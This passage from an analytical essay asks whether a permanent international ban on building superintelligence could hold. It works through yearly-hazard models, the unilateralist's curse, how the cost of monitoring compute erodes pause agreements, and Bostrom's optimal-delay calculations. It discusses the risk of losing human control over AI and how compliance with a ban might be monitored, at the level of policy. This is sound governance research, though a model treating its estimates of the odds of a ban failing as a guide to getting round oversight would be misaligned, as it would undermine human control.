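But Jones's planner has no rivals, so his model cannot show that rivalry is harmless. In the table, two countries that agree the risk is 30 percent still end up in a race that both regret. Barnett would be right if the benefits were shared equally. If everyone got 0.6 from a safe superintelligence, whoever built it, nobody would build one once *p* passed 1/6, and the prisoner's dilemma would disappear. His comment is therefore hard to reconcile with his essay, which argues that countries cannot resist a technology that gives its owners an overwhelming advantage.

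Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the precipice*, said in the same discussion that he thinks the American and Chinese governments could stop their own companies if they believed the danger was serious, but that foreign competition means they would have to be much more convinced. The game gives a rough idea of how much more. One authority in charge of both countries would forbid building once *p* passed 1/6, whereas a country deciding for itself would wait until *p* passed 1/2, even if it trusted its rival.

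### One mistaken builder

Even if nobody wanted an advantage and nearly everyone judged the risk correctly, somebody might still go ahead by mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe groups whose members all want what is best for everyone, but where any member can take a step that affects everyone and may misjudge it. The most optimistic member decides for the whole group, and the bigger the group, the more likely that member is to be badly wrong. For example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin did so because he thought a few would do little harm, and their descendants stripped huge areas of farmland.

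Suppose that superintelligence is too dangerous to build, and that each of 10 able actors has an independent 5 percent chance of judging it safe and building it. The chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With two actors it is about 10 percent, and with 100 it is over 99 percent. The objector's argument can therefore hold even if most governments are cautious and none is malicious.

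The calculation assumes the actors make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same research, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that somebody went ahead could be much closer to 5 percent. Bostrom and colleagues also think that careful actors can protect themselves. A government that wants to build when nine others have looked at the evidence and refused should suspect that it is the one making the mistake. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* likewise argues that people who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. But this reasoning will not do much to restrain a government that thinks the others refused out of timidity, or that wants the power for itself.

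Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. A ban would turn that principle into law, since a builder would have to persuade other governments first. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues admit history does not clearly support the principle. The curse can also work against a ban. If a treaty needed the consent of all 10 actors, and each had a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one refused to sign would be 40 percent.

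### The facts that decide the matter

Whether a permanent ban is wise depends mostly on the actual risk of losing control, but that risk deters only people who believe in it. If most governments recognized a high risk, inspectors would have only a few stubborn or mistaken actors to stop. If most dismissed it, the ban would have to restrain countries that still wanted to build superintelligence. The ban's supporters therefore need evidence that persuades rival governments, including those that suspect the warnings are a trick to slow them down.

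If researchers learned how to control superintelligence, *p* would fall and governments would have more reason to build it. Supporters of a conditional prohibition would welcome this, because they want the prohibition to last only until superintelligence can be controlled. A permanent ban would lose much of its support as the fear of losing control faded, just when superintelligence became more valuable to whoever broke the ban.

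The number of actors able to build superintelligence depends largely on *N*, the smallest effort that could succeed. If a modest laboratory were ever enough, even a very widespread fear of losing control would probably not sustain the ban, because the ban would depend on the judgement of the most optimistic person who could afford such a laboratory.

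## Whether "not built so far" can become "never built"

A ban on superintelligence has to hold every year, and each year brings some chance that somebody breaks it and succeeds. If that chance falls fast enough over time, the ban could hold forever. An objector can argue that even small yearly chances must eventually add up to certainty, which is true if the chance never falls.

### Adding up the yearly hazard

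The yearly hazard, *h(t)*, is the probability that somebody builds superintelligence in year *t* if nobody has built it before. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a monthly hazard of the same kind for an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 12 percent over a year, but the probability of losing control during that year is only about 11 percent, because people who lose control for good in March cannot lose it again in April. In general, a total hazard of *H* leaves a probability of *e⁻ᴴ* that the event does not happen. The chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence is therefore:

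*P(never) = exp(−∫h(t) dt)*

The integral adds up the hazard over all future years. If the hazard stays at 1 percent a year, about 37 percent of bans will last a century and about 1 in 22,000 will last a thousand years. None will last forever, because the total hazard grows without limit.

In *Nuclear War*, the cryptographer Martin Hellman made this argument by imagining someone who plays Russian roulette every day. With 600 chambers in the revolver instead of six, the player can expect to live a hundred times longer but still dies in the end. Hellman thought that even scrapping every nuclear weapon would not change this logic, because people would still know how to build new ones. But he wanted people to change the behaviour that creates the yearly risk, which he compared to putting down the gun, and he did not conclude that nuclear war would happen whatever anyone did.

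Suppose the hazard of building superintelligence starts at 1 percent a year and halves every 50 years. The total hazard over all future years is then 0.01 × 50/ln 2, or about 0.72, and the chance that nobody ever builds it is about 49 percent. The table gives this chance for other starting hazards and rates of decline.

| Hazard in the first year | Halves every 10 years | Halves every 50 years | Halves every 200 years |
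|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 93% | 75% |
| 1% | 87% | 49% | 6% |
| 5% | 49% | 3% | Almost 0% |

A ban that is weak at first can do as well as a stronger one if it improves faster. Others have made similar calculations for nuclear war and human extinction. According to The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), the physicist Richard Garwin calculated that if the risk of nuclear war was 1 percent this year and people cut it by a fifth every year, the total risk over all time would be only 5 percent. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *What is existential security*, calculates that if the risk of extinction starts at 1 percent per century and falls by a tenth each century, humanity has a better than 90 percent chance of never going extinct from the causes included in that risk.

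However, a falling hazard does not always give a ban a chance of lasting forever. If the hazard started at 1 percent a year and fell to a half of 1 percent after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300 and so on, half of all bans would last a century and 9 percent would last a thousand years. None would last forever, even though the hazard approaches zero. If the hazard fell faster, to a quarter of 1 percent after 100 years, a ninth after 200 and so on, its sum over all years would be finite and 37 percent of bans would never fail.

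*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) identifies another way that efforts to reduce a risk can fail. If people cut the annual risk of war by the same percentage every year, the eventual probability of war stays below 1, but if that percentage itself shrinks at a constant rate, war becomes certain in the long run. For example, enforcers of a ban might cut a 1 percent annual risk of failure by 5 percent in the first year, 4.5 percent in the second, and so on, with each cut a tenth smaller than the last. The risk would level off at about 0.6 percent a year, and the ban would eventually fail.

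The inevitability objection therefore holds only if the hazard levels off above zero or falls too slowly. Evidence that somebody will be tempted to build superintelligence does not show this, because the temptation could persist while the chance of success kept falling.

A ban also doesn't need to last forever. *What is existential security* observes that a constant yearly risk can be harmless if it is small enough for the time available. If humanity lasted another million years, a constant risk of one in 100 million a year would leave a 99 percent chance that nobody built superintelligence in that time. But nobody knows how to make a human institution that reliable, so supporters of a permanent ban have to hope the risk keeps falling.

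### What raises and lowers the hazard

The hazard is roughly the number of serious attempts per year multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. One attempt per decade with a 10 percent chance of success gives a hazard of 1 percent a year.

More efficient methods would increase both numbers. Scher and colleagues want to forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, but they point out that better algorithms and data quickly make models trained at any fixed scale more capable. A limit that is safe in one decade could be too high in the next. The danger could also increase suddenly. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI systems might be one breakthrough or five away from being able to build smarter systems, and that nobody knows which.

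The hazard also rises as more people become able to try to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Memory fades too, since a ban that works produces no disasters to remind voters why they wanted it.

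An agreement can weaken even while everyone obeys it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that pause AI development but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. The later a country starts to cheat, the more chips it has and the faster it catches up. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to reach the level at which its rival paused if it cheated at the start, but less than six months if it waited two years. Its rival would have less time to respond, so both would need to spend more on monitoring. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth.

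Gan's numbers are illustrative, and small changes in them matter a lot. Halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement worth keeping for about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. The decline also depends on the growth in computing power. Governments could stop the decline by limiting the number of chips as well as their use, but that would also restrict everyone who wanted chips for other purposes.

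Monitoring is probably the most direct way to lower the hazard. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Norms would help too, since students rarely train for a career that is both illegal and disreputable, and a field without students loses its skills. Hellman's worry about permanent knowledge applies less to superintelligence than to nuclear weapons, because nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence.

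Ord suggests that risk might fall without ever-greater effort because a good institution, once built, can lower the risk in many later centuries. He also thinks the supply of new dangerous technologies may run out, much as Bostrom's box of sand eventually fills.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) offers an economic reason why "not built so far" might become "never built". In one of their models, each technological advance makes a catastrophe more likely but also makes people richer, and richer people will sacrifice more consumption for safety. If people value extra consumption sufficiently less as they grow richer, the danger rises and then falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. But the model assumes a single planner who makes all the decisions, whereas a ban would depend on rival governments. A richer world could also afford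 more secret laboratories.

They warn that if technology stops at a level that carries some yearly danger, the danger never goes away and a catastrophe eventually happens. They imagine humanity sent back to 1924 again and again, with a new chance of nuclear war each time. By the same reasoning, a ban would eventually fail if everything that affects the hazard stayed the same, so its enforcers would have to keep getting better at enforcing it. In another of their examples, safety measures divide the danger by roughly the square of time, while technology multiplies it by time to the power *k*. Survival is possible if *k* is below 1 and impossible if it is above 1, so safety has to improve a good deal faster than technology adds to the danger.

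Trammell and Aschenbrenner also cite the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted, without a strong defence, that humanity's present danger is temporary. The same complaint applies to supporters of a permanent ban. They can name several things that would lower the hazard, but none guarantees that it would keep falling for centuries.

The years are also not independent of one another. The Strategist objects to comparisons between nuclear war and coin tosses because people react to what has just happened. Nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it so likely in 1962. If inspectors found a secret superintelligence project just before it succeeded, frightened governments might likewise tighten the ban. They might also conclude that others were cheating and start their own projects.

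### Other ways the danger could end

Superintelligence could stop being a danger before anyone builds a dangerous one. Suppose that each year there is a 1 percent chance that someone builds a dangerous superintelligence and a 1 percent chance of a lasting change that removes the danger, such as a proven safe method or global enforcement. The two are equally likely to come first, so the chance that a dangerous superintelligence is ever built is one half, even if the yearly chances never change.

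If *h* is the yearly chance of a dangerous build and *r* is the yearly chance of the lasting change, the chance that the dangerous build comes first is *h/(h + r)*. With *h* at 1 percent, that chance is 25 percent if *r* is 3 percent and 91 percent if *r* is 0.1 percent. If *h* and *r* are equal, the chance is one half, whether both are 1 percent or 0.01 percent, but the average wait for one of the two events rises from 50 years to 5,000. A ban that slowed safety research as much as it slowed dangerous research would therefore gain time without improving the odds.

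Safety research might also help a ban last longer. In Gan's example, adding verified safety research by both countries gives them reason to keep the agreement for about 25 months instead of 19.

Somebody would probably build superintelligence once a method was proven safe, but nobody would if enforcement became durable. Suppose a proven safe method and durable enforcement each had a 0.5 percent chance of arriving per year, and a dangerous build had a 1 percent chance. Dangerous superintelligence would then be built in 50 percent of cases, safe superintelligence in 25 percent and none in 25 percent. The objector's forecast that somebody eventually builds superintelligence would be correct in three out of four cases, but in a third of those the ban would have served its main purpose by preventing a build until a safe method existed.

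A strictly permanent ban would stay in force even after somebody found a safe method, unless a later government repealed it. Other proposals are meant to end. Scher and colleagues say that the halt they propose could last for decades. Gan analyses Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project to pause development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. If a pause has a constant 1 percent chance of failing each year, a five-year pause has a 95 percent chance of lasting its full term, and a thirty-year one has a 74 percent chance.

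The value of *r* is even harder to estimate than *h*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard of losing control. People might also accept a mistaken proof of safety and start a dangerous build, believing the danger was over.

### What thirty quiet years can establish

Almost 30 years after Dolly the sheep, there is still no proven human clone. If the yearly chance of one had been 10 percent, the chance of 30 years without a clone would have been about 4 percent, so a yearly chance much above 10 percent is unlikely. But the 30 years are weak evidence for choosing between lower values, because the chance of seeing no clone in that time would be about 74 percent if the yearly chance were 1 percent, and more than 99 percent if it were 0.01 percent.

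Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that people have given up human cloning for good, and a 90 percent chance that each year carries a 1 percent risk of someone cloning a person. Thirty years without a clone should raise the 10 percent to only about 13 percent. Barnett and colleagues are therefore right that one generation without a clone is weak evidence about whether people can resist a technology, but it is equally weak evidence that someone will eventually clone a person.

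After *n* years without an event, statisticians can rule out a constant annual hazard above about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Thirty years without one gives a limit of 10 percent, and lowering it to 0.1 percent would take 3,000 years.

Nuclear war presents the same difficulty. In a later chapter, Hellman compared the first 66 years of nuclear deterrence to 66 coin tosses that all came up tails, which makes it hard to estimate the chance of heads. In *An existential discussion*, Hellman and Cerf (2021) debate whether anyone should attempt an estimate. Hellman concedes that nobody can tell a risk of 1 percent a year from one of 2 percent, but he thinks the extremes can be ruled out. An estimate of 1 percent a day, for example, is far too high, because nuclear war would then be almost certain within a year.

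Near misses provide more information than quiet years do. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. One such crisis in 66 years would imply a risk of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 percent a year from crises of that kind alone. This estimate is rough because it depends on one crisis and one man's guess, but it is more informative than the absence of war alone. Inspectors enforcing a ban on superintelligence could make similar estimates from the number of secret projects they found and how close each had come to success.

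Some common methods of estimation rule out "never" from the start. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of an event next year at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* years without one. That is about 3 percent after 30 years and 0.1 percent after 1,000. The yearly chance keeps falling, but so slowly that the chances add up without limit over future years. The rule therefore implies that the event is certain to happen eventually, even if a ban has already prevented it for a million years. This follows from the rule's starting assumption that every constant yearly chance between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely, which gives no weight to a chance of exactly zero.

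Uncertainty about the hazard also makes a very long ban more likely than the average hazard implies. A comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, a forum post about valuing the distant future, cites the economist Martin Weitzman's finding that the lowest plausible discount rate sets the average over long periods. The same mathematics applies to hazards. Suppose a ban is equally likely to have a constant hazard of 1 percent or 0.01 percent a year. A ban with the average hazard, about 0.5 percent, would have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. But the real chance is about 45 percent, because the ban will probably last if its hazard is the lower one.

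A ban that has lasted a long time is therefore likely to be one of the sturdier ones, even if it has not grown stronger over time. People living under a 500-year-old ban could reasonably expect it to last much longer than its founders could have expected, but they could not conclude that it would last forever.

### Which technologies get counted

Historians could try to make up for the short record of cloning by studying many technologies together. A hundred comparable technologies, each unbuilt for 30 years, would supply 3,000 years of evidence. But deciding which technologies are comparable is hard.

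If Matthijs Maas is right that unbuilt weapons leave few records, any such list probably undercounts cases of restraint. Officials may even have turned down technologies that nobody now realises were ever an option.

The opposite mistake is to count every abandoned idea as an example of restraint. Edward Teller's 10-gigaton bomb makes a list of forgone weapons look more impressive, but armed forces had little use for it. A forgone technology may also be developed later, as the nuclear-powered cruise missile was after half a century.

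These mistakes can change the answer substantially. Suppose a historian finds 20 tempting technologies, of which people built 15, or 75 percent. If people also held back from building 20 others and left no record of it, they built only 38 percent. If the list was complete but four of the five unbuilt technologies were useless, people built 94 percent of those worth having. Both results fit the same archive, so a count of past cases can support either side until someone settles which cases to include.

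### What would count against inevitability

Drago objects that a claim of inevitability with no deadline is unfalsifiable, and also describes a second way to protect the claim from evidence. If a possible technology never appears, believers can say that it must not have offered a decisive advantage. They are then judging how useful a technology was by whether people built it, which makes the rule that people build every decisive technology true by definition.

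Forecasts about human cloning show the problem with leaving out a deadline. After Dolly the sheep was cloned, President Clinton stopped federal funding for research on human cloning. According to *The Myth of Technological Inevitability*, contributors to Wired thought this was futile because a privately funded "rogue lab", or perhaps China, would do the work anyway. Nobody has shown that either did, but a forecaster who gave no date can still say that someone will clone a human.

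The British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow took a greater risk of being proved wrong in 1960, when he called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". By 1970 no such war had happened, so he was wrong. Yet The Strategist reports that many people thought a war within a century would justify him. With that deadline, his forecast can't be proved wrong until 2060.

Drago's criticism is fair when the inevitability claim has no deadline, but it also applies to supporters of a permanent ban who say the ban will hold forever. A single superintelligence would refute their claim, but no number of years without one could confirm it.

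Barnett and colleagues' claim is easier to test when they limit it to technologies with quick, overwhelming advantages. A fair test would use judgments of those advantages made before anyone knew the outcome. A historian could collect old assessments by generals, investors and scientists, pick out the technologies they considered feasible, decisive and irreplaceable, and count how many of those that people made a serious effort to stop still appeared within 50 years. If many did not, that would seriously weaken the claim. The sample might be very small, though, because people have rarely made such an effort.

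An objector could also state in advance the hazard, meaning the probability that a ban fails in a given year. Someone who puts it at 5 percent for an enforced worldwide ban should expect only about 5 percent of such bans to last 60 years, so a ban that lasted that long would be good evidence against the forecast. For a forecast of 1 percent, equally strong evidence would take about 300 years. Annual inspections could provide an earlier test. If inspectors found fewer secret projects each decade, and those projects were further from success, the hazard would probably be falling, unless the inspectors were getting worse at finding them.

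### "Eventually" and "soon"

*On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) argues that the word "inevitable" lets people move from claims about the distant future to conclusions about the present. Humans may not be the leading intelligence in the universe a million years from now, but it doesn't follow that anyone should build superintelligence today. Over a long enough period almost anything can happen, and thermodynamics alone makes human extinction inevitable.

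Borretti suggests replacing "inevitable" with "*n*-inevitable", meaning inevitable within *n* years. If "inevitable" means at least 95 percent likely, a constant hazard of 10 percent a year makes superintelligence 30-inevitable, and a hazard of 1 percent makes it 300-inevitable. If the hazard starts at 1 percent and halves every 50 years, superintelligence is not *n*-inevitable for any *n*, because the total probability of building it never rises above 51 percent.

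Borretti denies that superintelligence is even 10-inevitable. Only the United States and China are competing to build it, and a handful of companies have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance the technology slightly. This is a good reason to think that governments could stop it in the near future, but a much weaker reason to expect a ban to hold in 2150, when chips could be far cheaper and many more countries could compete. Borretti therefore answers people who say that superintelligence is coming soon whatever anyone does, but mostly doesn't address the claim that a ban must fail eventually.

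The equivocation can also help a ban's supporters. They might show that governments could enforce a ban for 20 years and then speak as if they had shown the ban would be permanent. Both sides need to say how many years they mean.

### Permanence in law

A law can be permanent even if nobody expects perfect obedience. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes a draft treaty under which members "shall not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence". This duty has no end date, but it is not a prediction that everyone will comply. Laws against murder have no end date either, although people commit murder every year.

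The comparison with murder is limited because a law against murder is still useful after someone breaks it. A ban on superintelligence could survive many failed attempts, but after one success it might have no purpose, and there might be nobody left to enforce it. The hazard therefore has to be calculated from successful builds, not violations.

Leaving out an end date can itself lower the hazard. If companies knew that a ban would expire in 2040, they could keep their research teams together and buy chips in advance. Under a ban with no expiry date, most of their staff would find other work. But governments might refuse to sign a treaty they could never leave. The NPT began in 1970 with a 25-year term, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Any of them can still withdraw with three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003.

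## What a delay is worth if it cannot last

Even if the objector is right that every ban on superintelligence eventually fails, a ban could still have been worth having. People often talk as if it could not. Grace suspects they habitually think that "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time". She has heard people object, for example, that nobody can plan to go without powerful AI until the sun swallows the Earth. She admits that her diagnosis may be unfair. But people who think this way skip line 5 of the inevitability objection, the claim that the delay is not worth its drawbacks.

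A temporary ban could help in two ways. People would get to live through the extra years, and they might learn how to make superintelligence less dangerous before it arrived. The main drawback is that a safe superintelligence might have saved many of the people who died in the meantime.

### The extra years

Suppose superintelligence would kill everyone, and no amount of research could change this. If a ban cuts the yearly chance that someone builds it from 20 percent to 1 percent, the expected wait rises from 5 years to 100. With about 8.2 billion people alive, each of those 95 extra years contains 8.2 billion years of human life, even though the outcome is the same.

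People alive now would not live through all 95 years. Someone who could otherwise expect to live another 40 years can expect only about 4 if the hazard is 20 percent, and about 29 if it is 1 percent. These figures assume that the chance of dying from other causes is constant. A ban that never failed would give them the full 40, so an imperfect ban that cuts the hazard from 20 percent to 1 percent gains them about two thirds as many years as a perfect one.

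These 95 years are a benefit only to the extent that superintelligence would be fatal. If it would be safe, people would spend them without cures and wealth they could have had.

### What people could learn in the meantime

Now suppose that research does make superintelligence safer. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if somebody built it today, *k* the rate at which research reduces that chance each year, and *h* the yearly hazard that the ban fails. If *k* and *h* are constant, the average chance of catastrophe when somebody finally builds superintelligence is:

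*p × h/(h + k)*

If *p* is 50 percent and *k* is 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent with a hazard of 20 percent a year and about 8 percent with a hazard of 1 percent a year, even though the ban fails in both cases.

This assumes that whoever breaks the ban knows about the safety research and uses it, which a secret laboratory in a hurry might not do. A ban could also slow the research. If *k* fell to 0.5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would be about 33 percent.

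The value of a temporary delay therefore depends heavily on how far safety research can get without frontier systems to study, and nobody knows how far that is. Grace lists the common argument that researchers do their best safety work just before someone builds the dangerous system. Bostrom (2026) makes a similar assumption in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He expects researchers to make moderate progress before AGI exists by studying weaker systems and developing theories. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to speed up their work. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

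In one of Bostrom's scenarios, research cuts the risk by 5 percent a year before AGI exists. Once it exists, the rate rises to 70 percent a year for about four months, drops to 25 percent for the next year, and then falls further. Those first 16 months would nearly halve the risk, which would take almost 13 years at the earlier pace. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* therefore finds that if a decision-maker can choose the speed of development as well as the length of a pause, the best plan is often to hurry to AGI and then wait. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With AGI five years away and a 20 percent risk, for example, the best plan in the model is to reach AGI immediately if possible and launch it after 1.3 years.

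A ban that stopped development well short of AGI would keep researchers in the slow phase. But Bostrom chose these rates as illustrations, not measurements. The windfall also requires a developer with enough of a lead to stop at the last moment, and he says any lead the front-runner has is only a few months. And it requires researchers to experiment on a very capable system without losing control of it, which supporters of a ban fear they cannot do. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest another use for the time, which is to create a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through the transition. That would take decades, so it would need a long ban.

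People could also use the time to find out how large the risk is. Bostrom models this with simple tests that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from about 20 to 17 percent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years, because good results let developers go ahead sooner. Bad results might also persuade reluctant governments to keep enforcing a ban.

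### Deaths and poverty

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, roughly 0.76 percent of the world's population. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation, and rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. The patient can wait for a better surgeon, though not for too long.

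Lost income is a smaller cost than it first appears, at least for people who are already fairly rich. In the second model of *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks what one-off risk of extinction a society should accept for AI that raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. He assumes that a year of life is worth six times what an average person consumes in a year, which is about the American figure. The answer depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *γ* is close to 1, society should accept a risk of up to 35 percent. If it is 2, the limit falls to 4.9 percent, and even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 percent, because the benefit a person can get from consumption has an upper limit.

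Longer lives make much more difference. If the AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk with *γ* at 2 would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent. This is because extra consumption loses value in this model as people get richer, while extra years of life do not. Jones adds that poor people would be more willing to gamble than rich ones, because higher consumption would benefit them more. A ban negotiated by rich countries could therefore hurt people in poor countries while barely affecting their own.

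In Jones's model, society must choose between using the AI and never using it, though he acknowledges that it might do better to wait until the risk was lower. Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds a six-month pause to the model. In his example, AI raises growth to 30 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction while it runs. The pause lowers that risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause usually does slightly more harm than good, because it postpones the growth. It helps only when extra consumption keeps its value fairly well and either people care more about the distant future or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. But the losses are around 0.4 percent of the value of the future, while the largest gain is over 3 percent. If nobody knows which case applies, that difference is a reason to lean towards pausing.

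### The break-even for people alive now

Take a 20 percent risk that superintelligence kills everyone, and suppose that a safe one would end ageing and nearly all other causes of death. If developers launch it now, each person has an 80 percent chance of surviving to benefit. If they wait a year, 0.76 percent of people die first, so the rest need slightly better odds to make up for it:

*0.9924 × (1 − new risk) = 0.80*

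The new risk has to be about 19.4 percent, so a year's delay is worthwhile on this count if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. In general, if the risk is *p* and the yearly death rate is *m*, the delay has to cut the risk by more than *(1 − p) × m/(1 − m)*. The required cut is smaller when superintelligence is more dangerous, because a person who dies waiting loses a smaller chance of being saved.

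| Whose survival counts | Chance of dying this year | Necessary cut if the risk is 20% | Necessary cut if the risk is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in their late eighties | About 10% | 8.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Everyone alive now, on average | 0.76% | 0.6 points | 0.15 points |
| A healthy 20-year-old | About 0.07% | 0.06 points | 0.01 points |

Old people and young people therefore have very different interests in a ban. Bostrom points out that many old people would accept some delay for the sake of their grandchildren, but that the grandchildren may want to hurry for the sake of the old.

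The most questionable assumption is that safe superintelligence would end ageing and that everyone would get the treatment. If it could prevent only a tenth of deaths, the necessary cut would be about 0.06 points instead of 0.6. A lag between the launch and the first treatments matters less, because delaying the launch would still delay the treatments. The calculation also leaves out anyone not yet born.

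By the same arithmetic, a ban can help people alive today only for a limited time. Over 20 years at the current death rate, about 14 percent of them would die, so research would have to cut the risk from 20 percent to below 7 percent for the ban to help them. Once a fifth of them had died, even a perfectly safe superintelligence could not make up for the wait. That would take 29 years at the current rate, and probably less because the survivors would be getting older. If the risk is 20 percent, a century-long ban would therefore leave people alive now worse off, whatever researchers learn, but if it is 50 percent, a ban lasting several decades could still help them.

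### Bostrom's optimal delays

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom makes a more elaborate version of this calculation. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that safe superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people a longer expected life as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to each life, the limit is 33 percent.

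He then adds the option of waiting while research reduces the risk. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column applies a 3 percent discount rate, under which people value a year of life less the further away it is.

| Risk now | Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Best wait with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
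| 50% | None | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 50% | 1% | Launch at once | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years |
| 80% | 10% | 14 years | 16 years |

The yearly falls in risk are relative, so a 10 percent fall reduces a risk of 20 percent to 18 percent after a year. Very fast progress favours a short wait because the work is soon finished, and very slow progress often does too because waiting achieves little. Discounting reverses some of the answers. With a 50 percent risk that never falls, people who value distant years fully should launch at once, while those who discount them should never launch. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, those who discount should launch at once too.

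Bostrom's paper probably overstates the harm of short delays. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he assumes that 2.5 percent of people die every year, starting now. That would be about 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged, and most of their deaths will come later. In the first row of the table, using the real death rate of 0.76 percent in his formula raises the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years, which is still far short of a permanent ban. Allowing for people getting older shortens the wait slightly.

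Other critics object to the whole approach. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal timing for superintelligence* says the calculation has "close to zero relevance for policy" because it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one. He also says in the paper that his models do not by themselves support any policy, partly because a badly run pause could make things worse.

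Bostrom also observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. When he assumes a fairly mild aversion to risk, the best delays get somewhat longer. Someone with a stronger aversion would presumably wait longer still.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion when he included people who do not exist yet. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated what humanity loses by taking longer to settle other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay would prevent more than 10 trillion possible lives.

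Even so, Bostrom concluded that someone who wants to maximize total happiness should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny part of what is available, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that standard, a one-year ban is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. The conclusion depends on assuming that future lives would be worth living, that creating them is good, and that their distance in time does not matter much.

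The 2003 paper found no such simple rule for those who consider only the interests of people already alive. They would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, a problem he took up again in 2026.

His figure of 10 million years leaves out the danger that humanity could destroy itself before it built superintelligence, for example in a war or with an engineered disease. Binder's 2021 paper *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs these background dangers against the one-off risk from superintelligence. If they add up to a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and a safe superintelligence would remove them, the break-even formula applies with 0.1 percent in place of the death rate. With a 20 percent risk from superintelligence, a year's delay then has to cut that risk by about 0.08 points. That is far more than a ten-millionth of a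 point, but only about an eighth of the cut that people alive now would need. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

Jones found a case in which caring more about the future makes people less cautious. If AI halves the death rate and society barely discounts the future, society should accept an extinction risk of more than 90 percent. A simpler example partly shows why. Suppose the same number of people are born each year and AI would double how long they live. A society that wants to maximize total years of life should then accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent.

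Jones and Bostrom differ mainly because they compare different choices. In Jones's model, a society that rejects the AI gives up longer lives for every future generation, as it would under a permanent ban. In *Astronomical Waste*, a society that waits still gets nearly all the benefits later, as it would under a ban that eventually fails. So an objector who says that a ban can only delay superintelligence cannot also say that it would deprive all future generations of the benefits. If the objector is right that the ban won't last, future people lose much less than they would under a permanent one.

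### If safety may be unsolvable

All these results depend on whether anyone can learn to make superintelligence safe. Suppose the risk is 50 percent today. There is some chance that 20 years of research would cut it to 5 percent. Otherwise, the problem is unsolvable and the risk stays at 50 percent. In either case, the ban fails after 20 years and somebody builds superintelligence.

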